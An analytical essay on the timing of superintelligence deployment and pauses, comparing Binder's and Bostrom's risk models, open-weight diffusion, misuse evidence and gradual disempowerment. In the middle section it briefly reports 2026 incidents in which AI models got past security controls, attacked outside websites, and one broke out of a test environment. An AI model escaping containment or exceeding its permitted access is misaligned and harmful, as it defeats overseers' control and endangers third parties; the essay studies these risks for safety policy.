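Safety research may also stall. Suppose research cannot remove some of the risk of misalignment, so that r falls from 20 percent towards 5 percent but never below it. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best time to deploy is after about 28 years, when r is 5.9 percent and the chance of success is 91 percent. Someone who insisted on waiting for the 1 percent limit given by the simpler formula would wait forever. That limit is right only if research keeps lowering r at the same rate.

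Deployment risk could rise while people wait. McAleese worried about a "hardware overhang", in which computer chips become so cheap during a delay that many groups can afford to build a superintelligence. Having more groups would intensify the race, and smaller ones might have no safety team. He also thought a war between great powers could end the cooperation that careful deployment needs. But he considered that genetically enhanced researchers might one day help alignment more than AI development, which would be a reason to wait. By Binder's rule, a delay during which r rises is worthwhile only if r will later fall far enough to make up for it.

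The model has only two outcomes, triumph or extinction. Binder sets aside futures with enormous suffering, which could be worse than extinction. Adding them lowers the acceptable risk. If a failed deployment leads to a future as bad as triumph is good, while other catastrophes lead only to extinction, the highest acceptable risk falls from about 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the wait grows by seven years.

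Binder also treats all win-states as equally good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a similar idea, which a sceptic might raise against its argument, that people can leave every problem except alignment to an aligned superintelligence. If the outcome instead also depends on who controls the system and what they want from it, the formula leaves out the value of time spent settling those questions. The rule should then compare δ with the proportional gain in the chance of alignment plus the proportional gain in how good a success would be. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, work that made a successful outcome 0.1 percent better each year would be enough to justify waiting, even after alignment research had stopped making progress.

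## Whether unaligned, spreading AI is a state to hurry through

AI systems short of superintelligence could make the wait in Binder's model more dangerous. Nobody can reliably align the systems that people already use, and more actors gain access to strong ones every year. That could be a reason to shorten the wait.

The argument for haste concerns the vulnerable AI period, the span in which AI can cause a catastrophe, isn't reliably aligned, and is spreading to more actors. It has four premises:

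1. Each year of the period carries a substantial risk of existential catastrophe.
2. The period ends at a more advanced stage of technology, with aligned AI and strong defences.
3. Faster development brings that stage sooner.
4. Faster development doesn't raise the yearly hazard, or the deployment risk at the end, by more than it saves.

### Who defends the argument and who rejects it

No published work seems to defend all four premises for AI. Aschenbrenner's growth model supports hurrying through a dangerous period, but it covers technology in general. In the model, safety comes from people's willingness to pay more for protection as they get richer.

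Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) comes closest to a defence. It compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without surgery, the patient's daily risk of death is small, but it rises slowly and adds up. The operation is immediately dangerous but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of life. Humanity likewise faces a background risk that "looks set to increase" if it never builds superintelligence.

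Bostrom expects this increase to come from powerful technologies other than AI, so he isn't describing the danger of unaligned AI spreading. He also counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom most of the danger in waiting is ordinary death. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching at once kills everyone, the launch lengthens the average life whenever

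(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant hazard of 2.5 percent a year. Nearly all of that comes from ageing and disease, which kill people without ending humanity. For someone concerned with humanity's survival, the relevant figure is the existential hazard, which Ord's estimates put at about 0.09 percent a year excluding AI. The case for haste then depends on how much unaligned AI adds to that hazard. Bostrom leaves an analysis that includes future generations to later work. Even when he considers only people now alive, he often favours moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

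In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

A high enough deployment risk can justify waiting through a very dangerous period. If a system built today had a 95 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of success would be 5 percent. Waiting fifty years at a hazard of 2 percent a year would leave a 37 percent chance of surviving to try later, so waiting would improve the chance of success if research brought deployment risk below about 86 percent.

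### How the danger spreads while the best models stand still

The yearly hazard could rise even if no laboratory ever trained a stronger model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that users can then remove the safeguards and copy the model beyond anyone's control. It calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

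AISI tested how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It used 70 short exercises, each testing a specific skill, and a smaller number of simulated networks that a model had to break into on its own. On the exercises, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

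Other measurements give similar lags. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that, since January, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. By October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on a cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it isn't clear that the gap in hacking is still closing. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since overtaken GLM-5.2. In a joint British and American evaluation reported by The Decoder, it too trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

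If the leading laboratories stopped today and the others kept up their pace, trailing models would probably catch up within a year. Falling costs would then widen access further. In AISI's tests, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the best models within a year.

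Suppose, as an invented example, that each independent actor with the strongest model has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, by malice or by accident. Ten companies would add an annual risk of about 0.01 percent, 1,000 organisations about 1 percent, and 10,000 about 9.5 percent. Real actors differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and defenders have more time to prepare for a model that isn't improving. But the example shows how a technology can become more dangerous as it spreads, even if it doesn't improve. The simplest growth models exclude this possibility because they assume that the risk depends only on the level of technology.

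Governments and companies can slow the spread. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reports that several Chinese developers had reduced the hacking abilities of their new models and that Alibaba had kept back the weights of its latest flagship. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Such measures affect future releases but not weights that people have already downloaded.

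If open-weight models stay four months behind the leading models, defenders have four months to prepare for each new ability, however fast development goes. At double the speed, they have twice as many abilities to prepare for in the same four months. So faster development can lower the total risk from spreading AI only by ending the period of risk sooner.

### What the evidence says about the yearly hazard

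The best experiment on misuse is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

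Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 percent) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

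AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more alarming. It reports that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This is compatible with the trial's findings, because a model can answer an expert's questions well and still fail to get a beginner through weeks of manual work. The trial tested beginners with models now more than a year old, so it doesn't show how much a current model would help a trained biologist.

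Even an exact estimate of this help would leave the hazard unknown. Suppose that novices working without AI had a 0.01 percent chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe with an engineered pathogen. AI would raise this to 0.014 percent under the trial's central estimate, and to 0.026 percent at the top of its range. But nobody has measured the actual chance without AI, and if it is a hundred times smaller than 0.01 percent, the chance with AI would be a hundred times smaller too.

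Another source of danger is that AI agents can reach real systems without permission, as several developers' models did in 2026. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, according to Ding and Anderson. Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment run by AISI, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, however, and there is no record for estimating how many small escapes to expect for each disastrous one.

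In October, researchers disclosed a wave of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But a strained security industry might also be a sign of what he calls "the system working", since more people are finding and repairing flaws. Disclosures rise when either attackers or defenders get better.

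According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers' reports and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Even an attack that killed thousands would be very far from ending humanity's prospects.

None of this evidence gives a yearly probability of existential catastrophe. An estimate would need the number of serious attempts and accidents each year, the chance that one succeeds, and the chance that humanity never recovers from the damage. The last figure matters most and is the least known. The claim that the vulnerable period carries a substantial hazard therefore rests on judgment.

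### Whether later AI brings strong defences

The best evidence that more advanced AI strengthens defences comes from software. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. Whoever has such a model first can choose to repair the flaws or exploit them.

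The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Developers could fix bugs without giving up new features, and even small organisations could afford an AI security team that works day and night.

But a repair protects people only once they install it. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, answers in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If he is right, stronger models will not end the danger until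 slow institutions can keep up.

Barak is less sure about biological weapons. He sees restricting what models will answer as a way to "buy time" for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this work is physical, so AI progress alone would not complete it.

### A break-even case

Suppose, for illustration, that the vulnerable period carries a hazard of 2 percent a year and ends when someone deploys a superintelligent system. The chance of catastrophe before deployment is 18 percent on a slow path that takes ten years and 9.5 percent on a fast path that takes five.

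Suppose also that on the slow path, the deployment risk is 10 percent. The chance of getting through both dangers is then 0.819 × 0.9, or about 74 percent. The fast path does equally well if

0.905 × (1 − r) = 0.737

where r is its deployment risk. This gives r = 18.6 percent. Haste pays only while it keeps the deployment risk below that figure.

More generally, if h is the yearly hazard and haste saves n years, the highest deployment risk the fast path can have is

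1 − (1 − r_slow) · e^(−h·n)

where r_slow is the deployment risk on the slow path. The total length of the period doesn't appear, because both paths share the years that haste doesn't remove. The table keeps r_slow at 10 percent and n at five years.

| Yearly hazard in the vulnerable period | Highest deployment risk at which haste pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.5% | 12.2% |
| 1% | 14.4% |
| 2% | 18.6% |
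| 5% | 29.9% |

Someone who expects the fast path to have a 16 percent deployment risk should go slowly if the hazard is 1 percent and hurry if it is 2 percent. Current evidence cannot distinguish between these two hazards.

How quickly safety research reduces the risk matters as much. If research lowers the risk by about 12 percent a year, five extra years bring it down from 18.6 to 10 percent. Binder's rule gives the same threshold in this case, favouring the slow path if research lowers the risk faster than that and the fast path if it does so more slowly.

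Hurrying might also make each year more dangerous, for instance if competing laboratories spent less time on security. If the hazard on the fast path were 3 percent a year instead of 2, the highest acceptable deployment risk would fall from 18.6 to 14.4 percent. At 4 percent, the five fast years would be about as dangerous as the ten slow ones, so hurrying would bring no safety benefit.

### If alignment needs time more than capability

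The break-even case assumes that faster development shortens the vulnerable period. That is doubtful if the period ends when researchers solve alignment, and if solving it depends more on years of study and experiment than on stronger AI. Faster progress in capabilities would then start the period earlier without ending it earlier.

Suppose that, at present speeds, AI will become able to cause an existential catastrophe in ten years and researchers will solve alignment in twenty. The table shows what happens when AI development, alignment research or both speed up, assuming a 2 percent risk of catastrophe in each year between the two dates.

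| What speeds up | Danger begins | Alignment solved | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Capabilities, to double speed | Year 5 | Year 20 | 15 | 26% |
| Capabilities to double speed, alignment by a third | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 18% |
| Both, to double speed | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Alignment only, by a third | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.5% |

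Doubling the speed of capabilities helps here only if it also speeds up alignment research by more than a third. It might, because stronger AI systems could do much of the research. But alignment researchers would have to trust the work of systems they cannot yet align, and some flaws may appear only after months of use. Speeding up alignment research by a third, with capabilities unchanged, reduces the risk as much as doubling the speed of everything.

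If the vulnerable period has already begun, faster progress in capabilities cannot bring its start forward, but it can make the period more dangerous. Suppose that alignment is ten years away whatever happens, and that the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent now and rises by half a percentage point each year as models improve. The chance of catastrophe over the ten years is then 26 percent. If models improve twice as fast, it is 42 percent, and if they improve half as fast, it is 16 percent. But if the same rise in annual risk comes only from the spread of existing models, the chance stays at 26 percent whatever the leading laboratories do.

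### When more advanced AI deepens the danger

Aligned AI might not end the period of risk either. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, a very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission does little but the total may do irreversible damage.

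In her scenario for 2040, AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, criminals can attack power grids through connected household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too quickly for workers to retrain. These problems make each other harder to solve, because a society that has lost trust in its institutions cannot easily agree on a response.

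Accumulative risk is a state risk only if the harm builds up with time. If existing systems do steady damage every year, reaching better ones sooner limits it, but if each new wave of AI does the damage and society recovers in between, speed makes things worse. Suppose society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 points in each of ten waves of disruption, and regains 8 points a year. It ends with 80 points if the waves come over ten years, 40 if they come over five, and 16 if they come over two. If society can collapse below 50 points, only the ten-year path avoids that risk.

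The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is. Societies have recovered from severe disruption before, and it is uncertain whether a build-up of such harms could be permanent. She quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", but a long decline could pass a point of no return without anyone noticing at the time.

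Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of a safe state more directly in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people because people can steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labour, and people spend much of what they earn on what they want. If AI does the work, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people, and people lose the income and bargaining power they could use to object.

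A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less need of its citizens' support. Those companies can use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain them. Firms that insist on human decisions lose out to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence their own future or to afford necessities, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

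They therefore consider it "not sufficient" to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, people as a whole could still lose control. In that case, reaching aligned AI sooner would also bring the loss of control sooner.

This changes the value of moving fast in the break-even case. The table gives the highest deployment risk at which the fast path is still worth taking, if some yearly hazard remains after deployment and the aim is to survive to a fixed date beyond year ten.

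| Yearly hazard after deployment | Highest deployment risk at which haste pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% |
| 1% | 14.4% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 3% | 5.4% |

Hurrying through the vulnerable period doesn't reduce risk if the later stage is just as dangerous. If the later stage is more dangerous, hurrying helps only if it makes deployment safer, which few people expect.

Barak is less pessimistic about politics. He thinks that as long as democracy survives, governments will have to respond if AI causes most voters economic pain, because dislike of AI unites American voters of both parties. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI weakens voters' influence while it takes their jobs. Who is right depends partly on whether voters demand a share of the gains while the economy still needs their work, because they will have far less power if they wait. Slower change would give them longer to notice and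 act, although they might not use the time.

Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly into a calculation with hazard rates, because it progresses with each task that people hand over to AI, whereas a hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year. Going through it faster doesn't reduce exposure, since people hand over the same number of tasks.

### If each new model is a fresh transition

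Each new model has abilities and flaws that nobody has studied, so training or releasing it could count as a transition. The vulnerable period would then be a series of separate risks, and hurrying through it would mean taking those risks closer together. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, because when a model breaks out of its test environment, the danger comes from the model rather than from the passage of time.

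On this view, the number of models and the risk from each one determine the total risk. Barak thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough work. Suppose, for example, that the first model adds 0.02 to cumulative risk.

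| Risk from each model compared with the one before | Chance of catastrophe after 10 models | After 20 models | With no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 8.5% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| The same | 18% | 33% | certain |
| 10% higher | 27% | 68% | certain |

Speed changes these figures only if developers learn from one model before building the next. In that case, a slower pace could make the risk fall with each model instead of rising, which would matter more than any risk avoided by moving faster. If misalignment shrinks anyway, later models add little risk, and the reason to get through the early ones quickly is whatever state risk exists alongside them.

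Spreading AI involves both transition risk and state risk, because each model arrives as a transition but leaves a lasting danger once its weights are public. Suppose that twenty models appear at a steady rate, and that each adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard from its release until defences against it are in place. If no defence works until an aligned system arrives with the last model, the spread adds about 0.20 to cumulative risk when the series takes twenty years and about 0.10 when it takes ten. Hurrying then halves the risk, which supports the argument for it. But as with the regulators described earlier, hurrying doesn't reduce the risk if defenders need a fixed time for each model, and it increases the risk if they can handle only a limited number of models a year.

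## At which stage a pause lowers risk

Pausing AI development keeps the world at one level of capability for longer. This adds state risk at that level's hazard rate, but it also gives researchers time to make the next step safer. The added risk and the amount researchers can learn both depend on when the pause comes.

An early pause comes before any AI system can cause an existential catastrophe. The hazard during the pause comes from other sources and is roughly 0.1 percent a year by Ord's estimates, so a five-year pause carries about a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. A pre-deployment pause comes when a developer has a dangerous system but has not yet deployed it widely. A late pause comes after wide release, when many actors have strong models. If the spread of those models has raised the hazard to 2 percent a year, as in the break-even case above, a five-year pause carries a 9.5 percent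 chance of catastrophe.

Suppose deployment risk would be 20 percent without a pause. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year pause lowers total risk only if researchers bring deployment risk below 19.6 percent. At 2 percent a year, they have to bring it below 11.6 percent, which means cutting it by about a tenth each year.

A late pause on new models also does nothing about the ones people have already downloaded. It helps mainly if defenders use the time to catch up, or if the developers of closed models also withdraw the ones they have released. But a pause adds risk only by postponing a safer state. If more advanced AI would not have ended the danger, people would have been exposed to it in those years anyway.

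The best time to pause would be when the hazard is low and researchers are learning fast. But the hazard is probably lowest early on, while researchers may learn fastest once they can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence models learning in detail, but the hazard he weighs it against is mostly death from ordinary causes.

### Where the 97 percent comes from

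In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient has to decide when to have the operation as well as whether to have it. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease, which represents the human condition, continues in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and illness, and superintelligence might cure both.

His go/no-go threshold of 97 percent, for launching at once instead of never, comes from two life expectancies, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The first is global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, minus the median age, a little over 30, rounded to 40. The second assumes that people of every age die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year.

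The threshold depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for medicine. The first row of the table assumes that superintelligence stops ageing, and the second assumes that it adds only twenty years to the average life.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
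| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom has since told a forum critic that he meant only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, on the stated assumptions, and not that such a risk is acceptable.

### How long existing people should wait

"Now or never" leaves out the option of waiting for safer technology. Bostrom's next model allows it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5 percent), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07 percent), r the deployment risk, and λ the rate at which research lowers it. Waiting a little longer reduces the chance of disaster by λ·r, but a fraction m₀ of the population dies without getting the longer life that a successful launch would have brought. At the best moment to launch, the gain and the loss balance:

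λ·r + m₁ = m₀ · (1 − r)

The small term m₁ is there because people who wait still enjoy the time they spend waiting. Solving for r gives the highest risk worth accepting:

r* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Apart from m₁, this is Binder's rule with the ordinary death rate in place of the existential hazard. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, r* is 18.6 percent. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for four starting risks.

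| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the top right replaces the published figure of 14.3 years, which was a misprint. A commenter found the error by rebuilding the model from Bostrom's formulas, and the formula above confirms it.

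As in Binder's model, very fast and very slow research can both favour an early launch. The wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and research is slow but still makes useful progress.

If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the best wait at a 50 percent risk with 1 percent annual progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Bostrom's fuller version adds some aversion to gambling with one's life. Even then, with a starting risk of 50 percent and research progress of 10 percent a year, the best time for existing people to launch is when the risk is still about 21 percent.

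### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then drops the assumption that research proceeds at a constant rate. In his Phase 1, before anyone has a system ready to become superintelligent, safety researchers can study only weaker predecessors. He supposes that this phase lasts up to twenty years and that deployment risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Phase 2 begins when the system exists. Researchers can then test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

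He divides Phase 2 into four parts. The last column of the table applies his rates to a system whose deployment risk is 20 percent when Phase 2 begins.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in deployment risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 8.1% |
| 2d | no end | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

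The first 1.3 years nearly halve the risk. At 5 percent a year, the slower of the two rates assumed for Phase 1, researchers would need almost thirteen years to achieve the same reduction.

Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur because they mark the ends of Phases 2a and 2b, when research suddenly slows. If the system is available today with a risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. At 80 percent it is 6.3 years, the end of Phase 2c. If twenty years of Phase 1 research first cut the risk by 10 percent a year, a pause of 3.6 months is enough even for a risk that started at 99 percent, since it has fallen to about 12 percent by then.

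He also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. Suppose Phase 1 would last five years by default and research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best plan for people now alive is to skip the five years, get the system at once and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to use the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years before deploying.

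All these rates are Bostrom's assumptions. His reasons for expecting a windfall are sensible, but nobody has measured one. He also assumes that developers can hold a dangerous system securely while they study it. He leaves out any extra danger from racing through Phase 1 and counts only the loss of the research that people would have done with more time.

### Death rates and safety tests

The arrival of very capable AI might change the death rate. Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be a rise, caused by new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war, because new medicines need years of trials before they reach most of the world. He models both a rise and a fall. The table uses the scenario in which the system is available today.

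| Starting risk | Best pause if death rates stay the same | If they double | If they fall to 0.07% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 7 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |

The prospect of medical progress could justify a longer pause. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom writes, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most of them would live to see it. A forum critic replied that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is, though he admits that it would change his conclusions a great deal. The objection seems fair, because the main tables assume a constant death rate, which makes their recommendations too hasty for a reader who expects good anti-ageing drugs by 2050.

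Testing gives a developer a reason to decide as evidence comes in instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the developer does not know whether the system's starting risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. The developer runs a test each time research has lowered the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. Such tests are crude, since three passes in a row only about triple the odds that the starting risk was 5 percent rather than 50 percent.

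The tests raise the expected benefit in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because the developer launches sooner after good results, and the average risk at launch rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People now alive still gain on average from the earlier launch, despite the higher risk to humanity.

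### Existential hazard in place of ordinary death

Because Bostrom counts only people now alive, ageing is the main state risk in his models. He also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but he left that analysis out to keep the paper from growing even longer and says he may never write it.

The first analysis leaves out the human future, as one commenter objected. Its go/no-go formula treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people, but in the second case the surviving 3 percent could rebuild. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons, apart from the numbers, to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance. This answer doesn't change the fact that survivors could rebuild.

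If the risk starts at 20 percent and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 8 months. With the same numbers, the best wait under Binder's rule is about 30 years if the only downside of waiting is an existential hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

The same substitution works for Phase 2. The table uses Bostrom's rates for Phases 2a to 2d, with a deployment risk of 20 percent when the pause begins, so the chance of success without a pause is 80 percent.

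| Yearly existential hazard during the pause | Best pause | Chance of success | With a 1.3-year pause | With a 33-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 85% | 84% | 18% |
| 2% | 1.3 years | 87% | 87% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 years | 89% | 89% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 92% | 89% | 92% |

People who disagree about the hazard by a factor of fifty can still agree on a pause of about a year, because it comes within three percentage points of the best result in every row. They would disagree about what to do after that, since a long pause gains a little if the hazard is low and loses a great deal if it is high.

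Whether a pause is worthwhile, and how long it should last, depends heavily on the windfall. If research on the finished system lowered the risk by only 5 percent a year from the start, no pause would be worthwhile at a hazard of 2 percent, and at 0.1 percent the best pause would last about 46 years.

"Slow to berth" therefore still holds when survival replaces life expectancy, provided that the windfall is real. "Swift to harbor" is less certain. If developers will pause for 1.3 years once they have the system, one more year of Phase 1 research, at 5 percent a year, lowers the risk at launch from 10.5 to 9.9 percent. That raises the chance of success by about 0.6 percent in relative terms, so approaching the capability more slowly lowers total risk if the hazard in those years is below 0.6 percent a year. Ord's figure for everything except AI is well below that. But if the spread of unaligned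 AI has already raised the hazard to 2 percent, hurrying is better.

Most people probably care about both themselves and the future, and even a modest concern for the future can justify a much longer wait. The commenter who found the misprint asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. At a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, they would expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and the best wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would lower the deployment risk from 18.6 to about 6 percent.

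### Whose preferences count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Haggstrom objects to what he sees as reckless policy recommendations. He calls the passage that limits Bostrom's paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

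Bostrom told forum critics that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", worth examining separately because ethics is complicated. He also warns in the paper that his models do not by themselves support any policy. These are reasonable defences, but he makes some of the paper's claims, including that surgery is the right analogy, without these qualifications.

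Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years, but he offers no survey to support this. Another forum commenter pointed to a survey in which Schubert and colleagues found that people do not see human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. Neither Haggstrom's guess nor that survey settles how much risk people would accept for a longer life.

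Haggstrom's stronger point is about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The patient decides in the surgery analogy, but a few companies or governments would decide on a launch for everyone, including people whose interests differ. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and that the young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting. An average over all of them hides that conflict. Getting the consent Haggstrom wants would take years, though, so his proposal would be a pause, and the harm from it would depend on the hazard at the time.

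### The case for a long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a global ban on advanced AI with no end date. According to Bostrom, the ban would also cover research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure that advanced AI needs. If superintelligence is as deadly as they think, the same calculation that favours a short halt under other assumptions favours a very long one.

Suppose the deployment risk is 95 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, while other hazards stay at 0.1 percent a year. Binder's rule implies that humanity should wait about 234 years, which would give it a 72 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent if it launched today. With the same inputs, Bostrom's count of existing lives gives a wait of 31 years, when the deployment risk would still be 69 percent. A halt of a few years would be far too short for anyone who shares the pessimism of Yudkowsky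 and Soares and cares mainly about the survival of humanity.

The plan works only if the background hazard stays low for generations. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the best wait in this example shrinks to 35 years and the chance of success is only 16 percent. Stopping new models while existing ones spread would not be enough. Limits on computing infrastructure might help, because they would also make it harder to run dangerous models that already exist.

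The plan also needs alignment research to progress without advanced systems to study, and Bostrom expects such work to go slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. Creating that team would take decades, so the proposal makes sense only as part of a long halt.

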